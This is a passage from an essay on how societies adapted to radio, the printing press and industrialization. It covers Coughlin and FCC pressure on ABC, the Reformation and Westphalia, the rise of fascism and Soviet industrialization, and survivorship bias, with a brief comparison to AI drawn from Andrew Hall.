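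Under the dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had long been common and backfired where it had historically been weak.

In the United States, private stations sold airtime to Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit whose program reached about 30 million people a week. Coughlin supported Roosevelt at first but turned against him before the 1936 election, and later broadcast anti-Semitic and pro-fascist views. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang (2021) used the effect of terrain on the radio signal to estimate how the broadcasts changed votes. According to the sciencenews.dk profile *Tianyi Wang*, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (a measure of how much exposure varied between places)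 reduced Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points.

Roosevelt still won all but two states, so Coughlin did not come close to deciding the election. But Wang found that the effect was larger among Catholics and lasted after Coughlin left the air. Branches of the pro-Nazi German American Bund were also more likely to form where people had heard more of his broadcasts.

Private broadcasters had given the demagogue Coughlin his audience. In 1939 their trade association adopted a code against selling airtime for controversial views, and most of his stations dropped him without asking listeners. In Germany, government control of radio had not protected democracy. Radio had no fixed political effect under either government or private control, so a great deal depended on who could replace the people in charge.

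### The FCC since 2025

President Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025. That September, Carr objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel on ABC. According to ABC's court complaint (2026), Carr warned that companies could act on Kimmel "or there is going to be additional work for the FCC ahead." ABC temporarily suspended the show.

The equal-time rule requires a station that gives one candidate airtime to offer comparable time to opponents. Congress exempted genuine news programs in 1959, and many talk shows relied on a 2006 FCC staff ruling that an interview on *The Tonight Show* qualified. In January 2026 the FCC (2026) warned that it had seen no evidence that any current talk show qualified.

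On April 28 the FCC (2026) ordered ABC to apply within 30 days to renew the licenses of all eight stations it owned. The order cited an investigation into possible discrimination and the stations' wider duty to serve the public interest. The licenses were years from expiring, and Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) reported that the FCC had not used its early-review power in more than half a century. Former FCC chairs and officials represented by Protect Democracy (2026) called the proceeding a serious violation of the Communications Act and the Constitution.

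Carr defends the review by appealing to much the same bargain that supported *Red Lion*. He argues that broadcasters get free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars and must serve the public in return (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). That bargain is a reasonable basis for clear rules that apply to every station. But "the public interest" is vague enough for officials to punish coverage they dislike while giving another reason.

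On November 25, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan concluded that this had probably happened and ordered the FCC to halt the review while the lawsuit continues. AliKhan found that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licenses eleven times in two years. The FCC argued that the court could not intervene until the agency had refused to renew a license, but the judge found that the threat alone could frighten a broadcaster. According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), ABC's lawyers said that, under pressure, the network's talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates before the fall elections, and Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, went on YouTube instead of television.

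Public stations depended on Washington for money. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to distribute federal funds to them, and usually approved the funds two years ahead to protect the stations from political pressure. In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress took back $1.07 billion it had already approved (Poynter, 2025). In January 2026, the corporation's board voted to dissolve it (MPR News, *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence*, 2026). Many stations have survived by raising donations and cutting spending. *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026) mentions a South Dakota host who lost her job and show, then returned as a podcaster after listeners gave money.

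### The audience outside the rules

Most American viewing now falls outside broadcast licensing. In June 2025 broadcast television's share of viewing fell below 20 percent for the first time, to 18.5 percent (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 streaming had 49.6 percent, and YouTube alone had 15.8 percent (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*). These figures from the ratings company Nielsen (2025) count only viewing on television sets, not on phones or computers.

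Broadcasters made some of these streamed programs, but the equal-time rule does not apply to them on YouTube. If Kimmel's interview with Talarico had aired on ABC's stations and the FCC had refused to treat it as news, Talarico's opponents could have asked those stations for comparable time, but they had no such claim against YouTube.

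## What happened between the printing press and a stable religious peace?

The United States had an effective radio law within about seven years of the first regular broadcasts, but adapting to printing took much longer. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, in western Germany, around 1450. The Peace of Westphalia ended Germany's great religious wars nearly two centuries later, and English books needed a license until 1695.

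### The spread of printing

Printers had set up presses in 205 European cities by 1500, according to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011). The British Library's catalogue lists 27,873 editions from before 1501. Book prices fell by about two-thirds in the fifty years to 1500. In an article for LSE, Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report newer evidence that prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for over a century, which amounts to a drop of about nine-tenths in a hundred years.

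Dittmar compared cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The two groups had grown at about the same rate in the 1400s, but over the next century the printing cities grew by at least 20 percentage points more. A second estimate, based on distance from Mainz, was 78 points. Most early printers had trained in Mainz or with people who had, and the alloy for casting type was a trade secret, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press. Ports gained most, perhaps because their merchants could use printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. City growth is a rough sign that people were better off, since cities grew by attracting migrants, but it doesn't measure how much power people had over government.

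### How printing helped Luther

Before 1517, the Catholic Church was the printers' most reliable customer. Pettegree, in *Print and the Reformation*, explains that printers especially valued orders for indulgences, certificates that promised donors to the Church less punishment for their sins. Martin Luther, a professor in the small town of Wittenberg, attacked indulgences in his Ninety-Five Theses of October 1517. Melchior Lotter, a Leipzig printer, had published a manual for the indulgence campaign, and in 1518 he published the first Catholic attack on Luther. A year later, he agreed to send his son to Wittenberg to print for Luther because the work was profitable.

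Luther wrote short works, many of them in German rather than Latin. Publishers of expensive Latin books usually printed one large edition and shipped it across Europe. A pamphlet could spread from a single copy carried to another city, where a printer could reset the text and have new copies on sale within two days, so the authorities could not stop the trade by closing one shop. By April 1521 printers had issued 615 editions of Luther's works. *Rethinking “Distance From”* (Zhao, 2023) cites an estimate that they produced some ten million pamphlets between 1518 and 1530. Most people could not read, but they could hear the pamphlets read aloud.

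Dittmar and Seabold found that book prices in a city fell by 25 percent when another printing firm opened there. Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several firms competed just before 1517. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws on public schooling and poor relief, so some townspeople benefited from the upheaval fairly soon.

### Did printing cause the Reformation?

Cities with presses might have turned Protestant anyway, perhaps because more of their people could read, although a simple comparison suggests they were less likely than other cities to do so. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) addresses this problem by using distance from Mainz, as Dittmar did. Aidt and Franck used distance from Sevenoaks in a similar way to study the Swing riots. By Rubin's method, having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Rubin's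 2012 version of the paper gives estimates for three dates.

| Year | Effect of an early press, adjusting for city characteristics | Effect using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

Rubin thinks the first method understates the effect because many early presses served the Church in cities where it was strong. The effect in the last column shrinks over time, probably because more cities acquired presses and politics began to matter more.

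Zhao doubts that distance from Mainz can support this conclusion. More than 120 cities had presses by 1480, so distance from Mainz can hardly have determined which cities had one by 1500. Neighboring places also tend to resemble each other, so distance from almost any point may seem to explain religious differences between them. Davide Cantoni's *Adopting a New Religion* (2012) found that places closer to Wittenberg were more likely to turn Protestant. Zhao reran the analysis with 25 other locations in place of Wittenberg, and distance from 24 of them also appeared to matter. Being close to Rome, the seat of the pope, seemed to make a city more likely to turn Protestant.

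Dittmar had already run a similar check on city growth, and only one of the six cities, Mainz, gave a clear result. Rubin's exact percentages are less certain. The evidence on competition avoids the problem because Dittmar and Seabold relied on chance events, such as printers' deaths, that changed the number of printing firms in a city.

Presses may have helped the Reformation, but they did not determine where it succeeded. Italy had presses in 56 cities, more than any other country, and stayed Catholic. England had presses in three, and left the Catholic Church after Henry VIII quarreled with the pope. Before the printing press existed, the followers of Jan Hus, whom a Church council condemned to be burned in 1415, defeated several crusades in Bohemia. Catholics and Hussites there agreed to tolerate each other in 1485. Luther had presses, but he also had a prince who protected him. The emperor,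 Charles V, made concessions to Protestant rulers partly because he needed their help against the Ottoman Empire.

### From the Peasants' War to Westphalia

In March 1525, during the German Peasants' War, rebels from southwestern Germany met in Memmingen and adopted the Twelve Articles. They demanded an end to serfdom, lower rents and the right of each community to choose and dismiss its own pastor. Printers issued about 25 editions of the articles within months. Many of the grievances, such as those over rents and church taxes, were older than printing. Luther first urged both sides to negotiate, then called on the princes to kill the rebels. The princes' armies crushed the revolt, and perhaps 100,000 people died.

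Charles V ruled the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German states. He fought its Protestant princes but never defeated them for good. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each prince choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. The peace did not protect Calvinists, who followed the French reformer John Calvin, or Anabaptists, whom Catholics and Lutherans both persecuted. It prevented another general war in Germany for 63 years.

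In France, Catholics and Calvinists, known there as Huguenots, fought eight wars between 1562 and 1598. Estimates of deaths, including from hunger and disease, range from two to four million. Rival noble families led the armies, so religion is hard to separate from the struggle to control a weak monarchy. In 1598 Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes, which let Huguenots worship in specified places, hold public office and bring disputes before courts with judges of both faiths.

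The edict also eased the commitment problem, because it let Huguenots keep garrisons in about 150 towns and castles. A king who broke his promises would have had to fight. Louis XIII did fight, and by 1629 he had taken away the Huguenots' military rights. They could still worship legally for another 56 years, so force had not been their only protection. But when Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, they could do little except convert, hide or flee, and some 200,000 left the country.

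The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, when Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Catholic king. It soon became a contest between dynasties as well. Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Habsburgs, the Catholic family that ruled Austria and Spain, and joined the war in 1635. Estimates of the Empire's population loss range from about 15 to 35 percent, and disease killed more people than battle. Dittmar cites a fall of roughly 80 percent in the output of German presses during the war. The war appears to have wiped out any economic advantage that printing had given Germany's Protestant cities.

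The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 gave Calvinists legal recognition. As Cantoni explains, it also fixed religion in the Empire as it had stood in 1624, so a prince who converted could no longer make his subjects convert too. Minorities that had worshipped publicly in 1624 could continue to do so. Other minorities could generally worship at home, though a ruler could still order them to leave. In the imperial assembly, Catholics and Protestants were to negotiate religious disputes as separate groups, so neither could outvote the other.

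These were mainly rules for coexistence among rulers and churches. Subjects gained some protection if their prince changed faith, but they had no say in the terms. The Habsburgs exempted most of their lands from the 1624 rule, and in 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered some 20,000 Protestants to leave.

### Slower rules for books

Rulers tried to control printers long before they made peace with each other. In 1487 the pope ordered printers to get Church approval before publishing, and in 1559 the papacy issued its first general Index of forbidden books, which the Church kept until 1966. In England, a royal charter of 1557 gave members of a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a monopoly on most printing. In return, they hunted for illegal presses.

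Licensing worked only while the government could enforce it. Hodder Education's *The Printing Press* reports that when it broke down on the eve of the English civil wars, the number of titles published rose from about 6,000 in the 1630s to 20,000 in the 1640s. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643 and again in 1662, then let it lapse for good in 1695. Members objected less to censorship than to the Stationers' monopoly and how officials ran the system. Writers could still go to jail for seditious libel, which covered much criticism of the government.

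When licensing ended, publishers also lost their main protection against copying, and they lobbied for a replacement. The Copyright Act of 1710 gave authors control over a new book for 14 years, and for another 14 if they were still alive. Authors could sell this right to a publisher. Scientists were already using journals to keep track of who had discovered what. The first two, one in Paris and one in London, began in 1665.

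Historians disagree about how much of this order came from printing itself. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing gave texts "fixity", so scholars in different cities could consult matching copies, correct the errors and build on each other's work. Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts. Pirated and faulty editions were common, so readers had to decide which printers and booksellers to trust. Johns has called the idea of a printing revolution "widely shared, apparently intuitive, and hard to dislodge".

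In "Pens and Heads", a review of Johns in the *London Review of Books*, Blair Worden notes that Eisenstein argued for the fixity of printed texts less insistently than Johns suggests. The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass grants that Eisenstein's thesis has problems but thinks the case that printing had revolutionary effects is even stronger than she made it. Both sides can accept that printing quickly made books plentiful. If Johns is right, though, people had to make printed books reliable through guilds, journals and law, and that took generations.

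### Did ordinary people gain power?

Political power did not spread downward in most of Europe, at least within a century of the printing press. Dittmar uses a classification by the economists Bradford DeLong and Andrei Shleifer that separates regions with relatively free institutions from those under autocratic princes. Of 202 cities, 47 percent were in free regions in 1400, 21 percent in both 1500 and 1600, and 15 percent in 1700. Most of the fall came too early to blame on printing, and the classification concerns limits on rulers rather than votes, but it shows no sign of power spreading downward.

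Many rulers grew stronger. Protestant princes seized Church property and took charge of the clergy. Charles V removed the craft guilds from power in more than twenty southern German cities between 1548 and 1552. The Dutch won independence from Spain, but wealthy families ran their towns. In the late 1640s the Levellers, an English movement, used pamphlets and mass petitions to demand a much wider vote. The army's commanders suppressed them in 1649, 183 years before the first Reform Act widened the vote. Pamphlets and petitions became lasting tools of protest, but most of the people who first used them to demand power didn't get it.

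### The comparison with AI

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press, which he credited with empowering ordinary people, or the atom bomb. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the hearing that AI could be "a printing press moment".

The political economist Andrew Hall makes a more careful comparison in *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026). He builds on the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician who traced modern democracy back to cheap printed books. Printing made information cheap, and Hall expects AI to make it easy to find, analyze and understand. People might then use AI to monitor their representatives or claim benefits they are owed. But Hall also recalls the massacres and wars that followed printing, which Europeans took about two centuries to get past, and he doubts that people can wait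 that long again.

Hall thinks AI is like the printing press only "to a point", because it is more centralized. Many towns had presses, and a printer could not alter a book after selling it, whereas a few companies run powerful AI models and can change them remotely. Governments may find a few companies easier to regulate than hundreds of print shops, but users also depend more on those companies. However, Hall points out that people now have centuries of experience with democratic government, which Gutenberg's contemporaries lacked.

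A stable religious peace came about two centuries after the printing press, but popular power took far longer. More than 340 years after Gutenberg began to print, Condorcet was writing in hiding because a French assembly that nearly all men had been entitled to help elect had ordered his arrest.

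## Why did some industrial societies turn to fascism or state socialism?

Germans in 1930 could use votes and unions to influence how technology changed their society, which most Europeans could not do in the first century after Gutenberg. Germany had also had social insurance for almost fifty years, yet by 1933 it was a dictatorship. Italy, Japan and Russia also industrialized, and their first experiments with a wide vote also ended in dictatorship.

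| Country | Who could vote | How competitive elections ended |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Men and women, 1917 | Bolsheviks closed the elected assembly, January 1918 |
| Italy | Nearly all men, 1919 | Mussolini's government banned opposition parties, 1926 |
| Germany | Men and women, 1919 | Hitler's government banned other parties, July 1933 |
| Japan | Men over 25, 1925 | Parties dissolved themselves under pressure, 1940 |

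Fascist movements combined extreme nationalism with violence against opponents. Once in power, they banned other parties but left most businesses in private hands. Under state socialism, a single party ruled and the government owned the factories. Historians disagree about whether to call Japan fascist, because army officers and officials took control there without a mass party.

### Landlords, farmers and conservatives

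In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), the sociologist Barrington Moore traced fascism to the countryside. In northeastern Germany, nobles who exported grain had forced nearly free peasants into serfdom in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Moore called such farming "labor-repressive" because landlords kept people at work through political force rather than the labor market. These landlords needed a strong state, and in the nineteenth century they found allies among business owners too weak to govern alone, who traded "the right to rule for the right to make money".

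In Moore's account, this alliance modernized Germany and Japan from above and left the old elite in place. Workers could still gain a good deal, as they did from German social insurance. After the First World War these countries became unstable democracies, which collapsed because they could not solve their problems or change their social structure. In Russia and China, business owners were too weak to be useful allies, and peasant revolutions led to communism instead.

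Moore planned chapters on Germany and Russia but dropped them, as The New York Review of Books pointed out. Evans's *The Myth of Germany's Missing Revolution* describes several German historians who also blamed elites from before industrialization. The historians David Blackbourn and Geoff Eley objected in 1984 that German business owners were not weak and got most of the laws they wanted without a democratic government. If Blackbourn and Eley are right, a strong middle class does not necessarily bring democracy.

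The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that countries that industrialized late had to build large, expensive factories quickly, and relied on big banks or the state to pay for them. Russia's government in the 1890s taxed peasants heavily and spent the money on railroads. A state that directs industry this way may have less need to bargain with independent business owners. But Sweden also industrialized late and became a stable democracy, so a late start was not enough to produce dictatorship.

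In *Liberalism, Fascism, or Social Democracy* (1991), the political scientist Gregory Luebbert argued that the outcome depended on small farmers who owned their land, not on the farmers Moore had blamed. Where liberal parties had not won over workers before 1914, socialists needed these small farmers as allies. In 1933 Sweden's Social Democrats agreed to support farm prices, and the farmers' party backed spending on public works in return. In Italy and Germany, socialists had organized farm laborers against their employers, and many small farmers turned to the far right.

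Ziblatt (2017), in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy*, instead emphasizes the role of conservative parties. British Conservatives built a party that could win elections under broad suffrage, so they could risk accepting democracy. German conservatives depended on unequal voting rules and outside lobbies, and their main party split in 1930. Harvard Gazette's *Daniel Ziblatt* (2018) lists Sweden, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium alongside Britain as countries with strong conservative parties, and Spain and Italy alongside Germany as countries without them. Britain and Germany were about equally prosperous, so wealth does not explain the difference between them, but Harvard Magazine's *Review of Daniel Ziblatt, “Conservative Political Parties”* finds the argument against wealth as an explanation harder to sustain for Western Europe as a whole.

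The R Street Institute cites Karl Polanyi's idea of a protective reaction against markets. Polanyi wrote *The Great Transformation* (1944) largely to explain fascism, which he saw as one form of this reaction. He argued that in the 1920s, protecting workers conflicted with keeping currencies convertible into gold, because convertibility required governments to balance their budgets. Labor parties had power in parliaments and owners had power in industry. Neither would give way, and fascists ended the deadlock by abolishing democracy.

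These theories differ over who mattered most, and comparing a dozen or so countries cannot settle the question because too many things varied at once. Studies of towns within one country give firmer evidence, though about narrower questions.

### Clubs and the Nazi Party

Political scientists often expect clubs to strengthen democracy, because members learn to trust each other and act together. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) tested this by comparing the number of clubs per person in 229 German towns and cities with a sample of Nazi Party membership cards. The club counts came from 1920s directories, which listed 22,127 clubs, nearly half of them for sports, singing, gymnastics or animal breeding.

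Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined the Nazi Party in German places with many clubs, compared with about 28 in places with few. After adjustment for population, religion and the share of blue-collar workers, a one-standard-deviation increase in clubs per person was associated with at least 15 percent faster entry into the party. Chess, hiking and music clubs predicted party entry about as well as military clubs did. In Marburg, a salesman named Emil Wissner joined the party in 1929 and recruited many members through his two gymnastics clubs.

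Where records survive, towns that sent delegates to democratic congresses during the revolution of 1848 had more clubs in the 1920s than other towns. People with quite different politics had built the networks that the Nazis later used, so nationalism probably does not explain why some towns had more clubs.

The link between clubs and the Nazi Party's success was strong in states with unstable governments and absent in the more stable states outside Prussia. In Prussia, which contained about half the towns, it was small and statistically insignificant. A coalition of democratic parties governed Prussia from 1919 to 1932, and its officials banned party uniforms and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking. The difference between Prussia and all the other states combined was too small to rule out chance, so the best evidence that stable government mattered comes from the smaller states.

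German unions defended democracy in March 1920, when a general strike defeated a military coup within days. But when the national government removed Prussia's elected government by decree in July 1932, union leaders did not call a strike. More than five million people were unemployed, so employers could easily have replaced strikers. On May 2, 1933, the day after Hitler's government celebrated May Day as a paid holiday, Nazi squads occupied union offices across the country.

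### Spending cuts and the Nazi vote

Germany added national unemployment insurance in 1927, two years before the Depression began. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, then cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. By 1931 the government had sharply shortened unemployment benefits and excluded most people under 21 from relief, though it later reversed some of this. Between 1930 and 1932, real spending fell by 8 percent in the states and 14 percent at the national level.

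*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) studied four elections from 1930 to 1933, using spending data for 98 cities and tax data for 1,024 districts. It followed each city over time and adjusted for unemployment and economic output. A one-standard-deviation increase in city spending was associated with a Nazi vote share 0.42 standard deviations lower (likely range 0.15 to 0.68). The unemployed more often turned to the Communists. The Nazis seem to have gained more votes from people who were slightly better off and had more to lose from higher taxes and reduced services.

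A city might have cut spending because its economy was collapsing, and the collapse itself could have driven voters to the Nazis. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues therefore compared neighboring districts on opposite sides of state borders, where economic conditions were similar but fiscal policy differed. Deeper austerity still predicted a higher Nazi vote. The timing fits too. The party's share fell from 37.3 to 33.1 percent in November 1932, after Brüning's successor began to ease the cuts, although the economy was also improving by then.

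German welfare programs did little to protect democracy when the government cut them just as people needed them most. Opponents of democracy also supported such programs. A 1932 Nazi pamphlet promised to do everything possible to maintain social insurance, and Hitler's government did keep it, while excluding and robbing Jews.

### Fear of socialism in Italy

Italy's Socialist Party opposed the First World War, and in 1919 it doubled its share of the vote to 32.3 percent. Its revolutionary wing had taken control and wanted to follow Russia's example. In 1920 workers occupied factories across the country, and the number of socialist-run local governments rose from 300 to 2,100. Landowners and business owners then began funding Mussolini's fascists, who had won no seats in 1919, and the fascists began attacking socialists and unions.

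William Brustein, a sociologist, argued that fear of socialism probably did not motivate people who voted fascist in Italy in 1921. *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that fear helped fascism grow, using data from 5,775 municipalities. Places that supported socialism differed in many ways from places that didn't, so the researchers compared municipalities by how many local foot soldiers had died in the First World War. Deaths depended largely on where a regiment fought and were unrelated to 16 prewar characteristics, such as literacy, strikes and earlier socialist votes, but municipalities with more deaths voted more heavily for the socialists in 1919.

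The researchers then estimated how much the socialists' gains between 1913 and 1919 added to fascist strength.

| Measure of fascist strength | Average | Part linked to socialist gains |
|---|---|---|
| Violent incidents per 1,000 people, 1920–22 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Chance of having a party branch, 1921 | 14.5% | 7.9 points |
| Fascist vote, 1921 | 5.1% | 1.3 points |
| Fascist vote, 1924 | 61.9% | 8 points |

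The estimates have wide margins of error. By 1924 Mussolini was prime minister and his squads were intimidating voters. War deaths did not predict fascist activity where socialists were weak. They should have if the deaths had led to fascism by producing angry veterans. The effect was larger where landowners had organized. In March 1921, for example, landowners in Montefiascone, near Rome, funded a fascist branch with 220 members in case peasants went on strike.

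In Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier model, a threat of revolution leads an elite to share power. The model leaves out the violent response of these landowners. Nearly all Italian men could already vote, and when poor voters elected councils that raised taxes and sided with workers in disputes, landowners paid armed men to drive the councils out. Some army depots supplied the men with weapons, and government officials often dissolved a council under attack instead of defending it. In October 1922 the prime minister wanted to send troops against about 25,000 fascists marching on Rome, but the king refused and asked Mussolini to form a government.

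A threat from below can therefore lead to repression as easily as reform, especially when the elite expects the state to help. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that most of the fascists' new votes came from the right and center-right. That supports Ziblatt's argument, because a strong conservative party might have kept those voters.

### Imperial Japan

Japan's constitution of 1889 placed the army and navy under the emperor rather than the cabinet. In 1925 its parliament gave the vote to men over 25, which raised the electorate from about 3 million to 12 million. In the same session it passed the Peace Preservation Law, which made organizing against the monarchy or private property punishable by up to ten years in prison.

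In 1931 Japanese army officers seized Manchuria, in northeastern China, without the cabinet's approval. Naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932, and no party leader headed a government again until after the Second World War. By 1940 officials had pushed unions into a patriotic labor organization that did not bargain.

In 1938 the same Japanese government created a welfare ministry and extended health insurance to rural areas, partly because the army wanted healthier recruits. The need for soldiers brought ordinary people medical care but no influence over the war.

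### Soviet industrialization

The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in November 1917 and allowed an election that month, in which they won about a quarter of the vote. They closed the elected assembly after a single session. In 1928, the Soviet government under Joseph Stalin began its first five-year plan, which set targets for heavy industry.

The plan required grain to feed factory workers and to trade abroad for machinery. Officials therefore forced peasants into collective farms, which had to deliver large quotas at very low prices. They deported about 1.8 million people as "kulaks", supposedly rich peasants, in 1930 and 1931. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over.

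Harvests fell, but officials kept collecting grain and exported more than 1.5 million tons in 1932 alone. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932–33 mostly range from 5.5 to 8.7 million. By one widely used estimate, about 3.9 million people died in Ukraine. About 1.5 million died in Kazakhstan, including more than a third of all Kazakhs. In January 1933 the government ordered police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine in search of food. Stalin's policies caused mass starvation, but historians disagree over whether he meant to destroy Ukrainians as a nation or to break peasant resistance everywhere.

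Industrial workers lost their independent organizations too. In 1929 Stalin removed Mikhail Tomsky, the head of the unions, who had wanted them to defend workers' interests. From then on, unions mainly pushed their members to produce more. A 1940 law made it a crime to quit a job without permission.

Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tons in 1928 to 18 million in 1940. Literacy among people aged 9 to 49 rose from 57 to 87 percent between the 1926 and 1939 censuses, and among women from 43 to 82 percent. Robert Allen, who named Engels' pause, argues that average consumption had also risen by the late 1930s, largely because peasants moved into better-paid city jobs. Other economists find that urban real wages fell sharply.

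Russia could probably have industrialized without the terror. In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013), Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues estimated that if the economy had followed its pre-revolutionary trends, production by 1940 would have been similar to the level under Stalin.

Soviet rulers depended on workers, peasants and soldiers as much as any government in Europe did, but they could ignore what those people wanted because the police and the party prevented anyone from organizing a refusal to cooperate.

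### How the dictatorships ended

Foreign armies ended the Nazi regime. German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed, and his government fought until the Allies had occupied most of the country. Japan surrendered in August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria.

Italy's own institutions did remove Mussolini. In July 1943 his party's Grand Council voted against him, and the king had him arrested. But this was more than twenty years after the king had appointed him, and two weeks after Allied troops had landed in Sicily.

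American occupiers then introduced much of what Japan's earlier rulers had blocked. Women gained the vote in 1945, and a new law protected unions, which over half of Japanese employees had joined by 1949. Land reform cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to about a tenth, which removed the landlords at the center of Moore's theory. But the occupiers also banned a general strike planned for February 1947.

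The Soviet Union corrected itself further, though slowly. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released most political prisoners, built millions of apartments and repealed the law against quitting a job. In 1964 they extended state pensions to collective farmers. But people still had no way to replace their leaders. When workers in Novocherkassk protested against higher food prices in 1962, soldiers shot 26 of them dead.

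Strikers had more success in Poland. About ten million people joined Solidarity, an independent union, in 1980 and 1981, before the government imposed martial law and banned it. After new strikes in 1988, officials agreed to partly free elections, and in June 1989 Solidarity won all but one of the seats open to it. Polish workers had the same leverage as before, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was unwilling to send troops to save allied governments. His predecessors had done so in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Gorbachev had also allowed contested elections in the Soviet Union, which broke up in December 1991.

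### Did democracy win in the end?

An optimist can reply that these dictatorships were temporary. West Germany, Italy and Japan became lasting democracies, and most of Eastern Europe followed after 1989. Their citizens learned from failure. West Germans, for instance, adopted a constitutional rule from Prussia that parliament can remove a chancellor only by choosing a successor. Portugal and Spain became democracies in the 1970s without a foreign invasion, after dictatorships of 48 and 36 years.

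But defeating Germany, Italy and Japan took a world war that killed roughly 60 to 80 million people, including six million Jews whom the Nazis and their collaborators murdered. It also required powerful countries outside their control. The Soviet Union, itself a dictatorship, did most of the fighting against Germany on land, then imposed one-party rule on much of Eastern Europe. Democracy has not won everywhere, either. Russia has returned to authoritarian rule, and China has become the world's largest manufacturer under a Communist Party that has never allowed a competitive national election.

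Even where democracy returned, it often came late in people's lives. Someone born in Leipzig in January 1912 was old enough to vote in 1932, when Germany held its last free national elections before Hitler took power. The next free national election in Leipzig took place in March 1990, when that voter was 78.

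## Is the record of success distorted by hindsight and selection?

Whether Germany adapted well to industry depends on when someone judges it. In 1938 it was a dictatorship, and by 1995 it was a stable democracy. People who argue from past adaptation choose which cases to judge and when to judge them, and both choices can make the record look better than it was.

### The planes that did not return

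The usual example of survivorship bias, or judging only from the cases that succeeded, comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald studied damage to American bombers. In the popular story, officers wanted to add armor where returning planes had the most holes. Wald told them to protect the engines, which had few holes because planes hit there had crashed.

In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman points out that Wald's surviving memoranda contain no advice about armor. But Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed that the military had been inclined to protect the parts of aircraft with the most hits.

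*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of Wald's memoranda, shows why damage to returning planes is not enough to identify the most vulnerable parts. If every hit on those planes is in one area, either the enemy never hit the rest of the plane or every hit there brought the plane down. Wald therefore needed outside information, including how many planes had set out and what share of hits each part would normally receive. In one hypothetical example, engines made up 24.8 percent of the area exposed to cannon fire but had only 14 percent of the cannon hits on returning planes. Wald calculated that a cannon hit on an engine would destroy the plane 53 percent of the time, compared with 17.5 percent for cannon hits in general.

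A historian who studies only countries that ended up with strong unions and free elections is in the same position as the officers in the story.

### Whig history

*The Whig Interpretation of History* (Butterfield, 1931) describes a related error, which comes from knowing how events turned out. Butterfield wrote that many historians sided with Protestants and Whigs and tended "to praise revolutions provided they have been successful". They searched the past for whatever resembled the present and arranged it into a story of progress. Butterfield accepted that nobody can entirely avoid thinking about the present, but thought detailed research usually showed how different the past had been.

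Religious freedom was one of Butterfield's examples. In his account, it came out of a long conflict between Protestants and Catholics, most of whom wanted to impose their own faith, whereas a Whig historian might credit it to Protestants.

According to an essay for the American Historical Association, Butterfield worried most about "abridgements", simplified accounts that seem morally clear because they interpret the past through present politics. "Machines caused hardship, and then Parliament protected workers" is such an abridgement. It omits the New Poor Law and the 31 years in which hardly anyone enforced the Factory Acts, so the protection looks like a natural result of the hardship.

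Butterfield did not reject progress altogether. The historian Haughton argues that he thought progress could result from opposing parties acting on each other, without any fixed goal. If that view is right, past reforms may be real progress, but they depended on each side being able to oppose the other.

### Seven powers, two dates

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives an example that suggests a fairer way to choose cases. David finds ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. This is hardly evidence for the diet, because David looked for people who had survived. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

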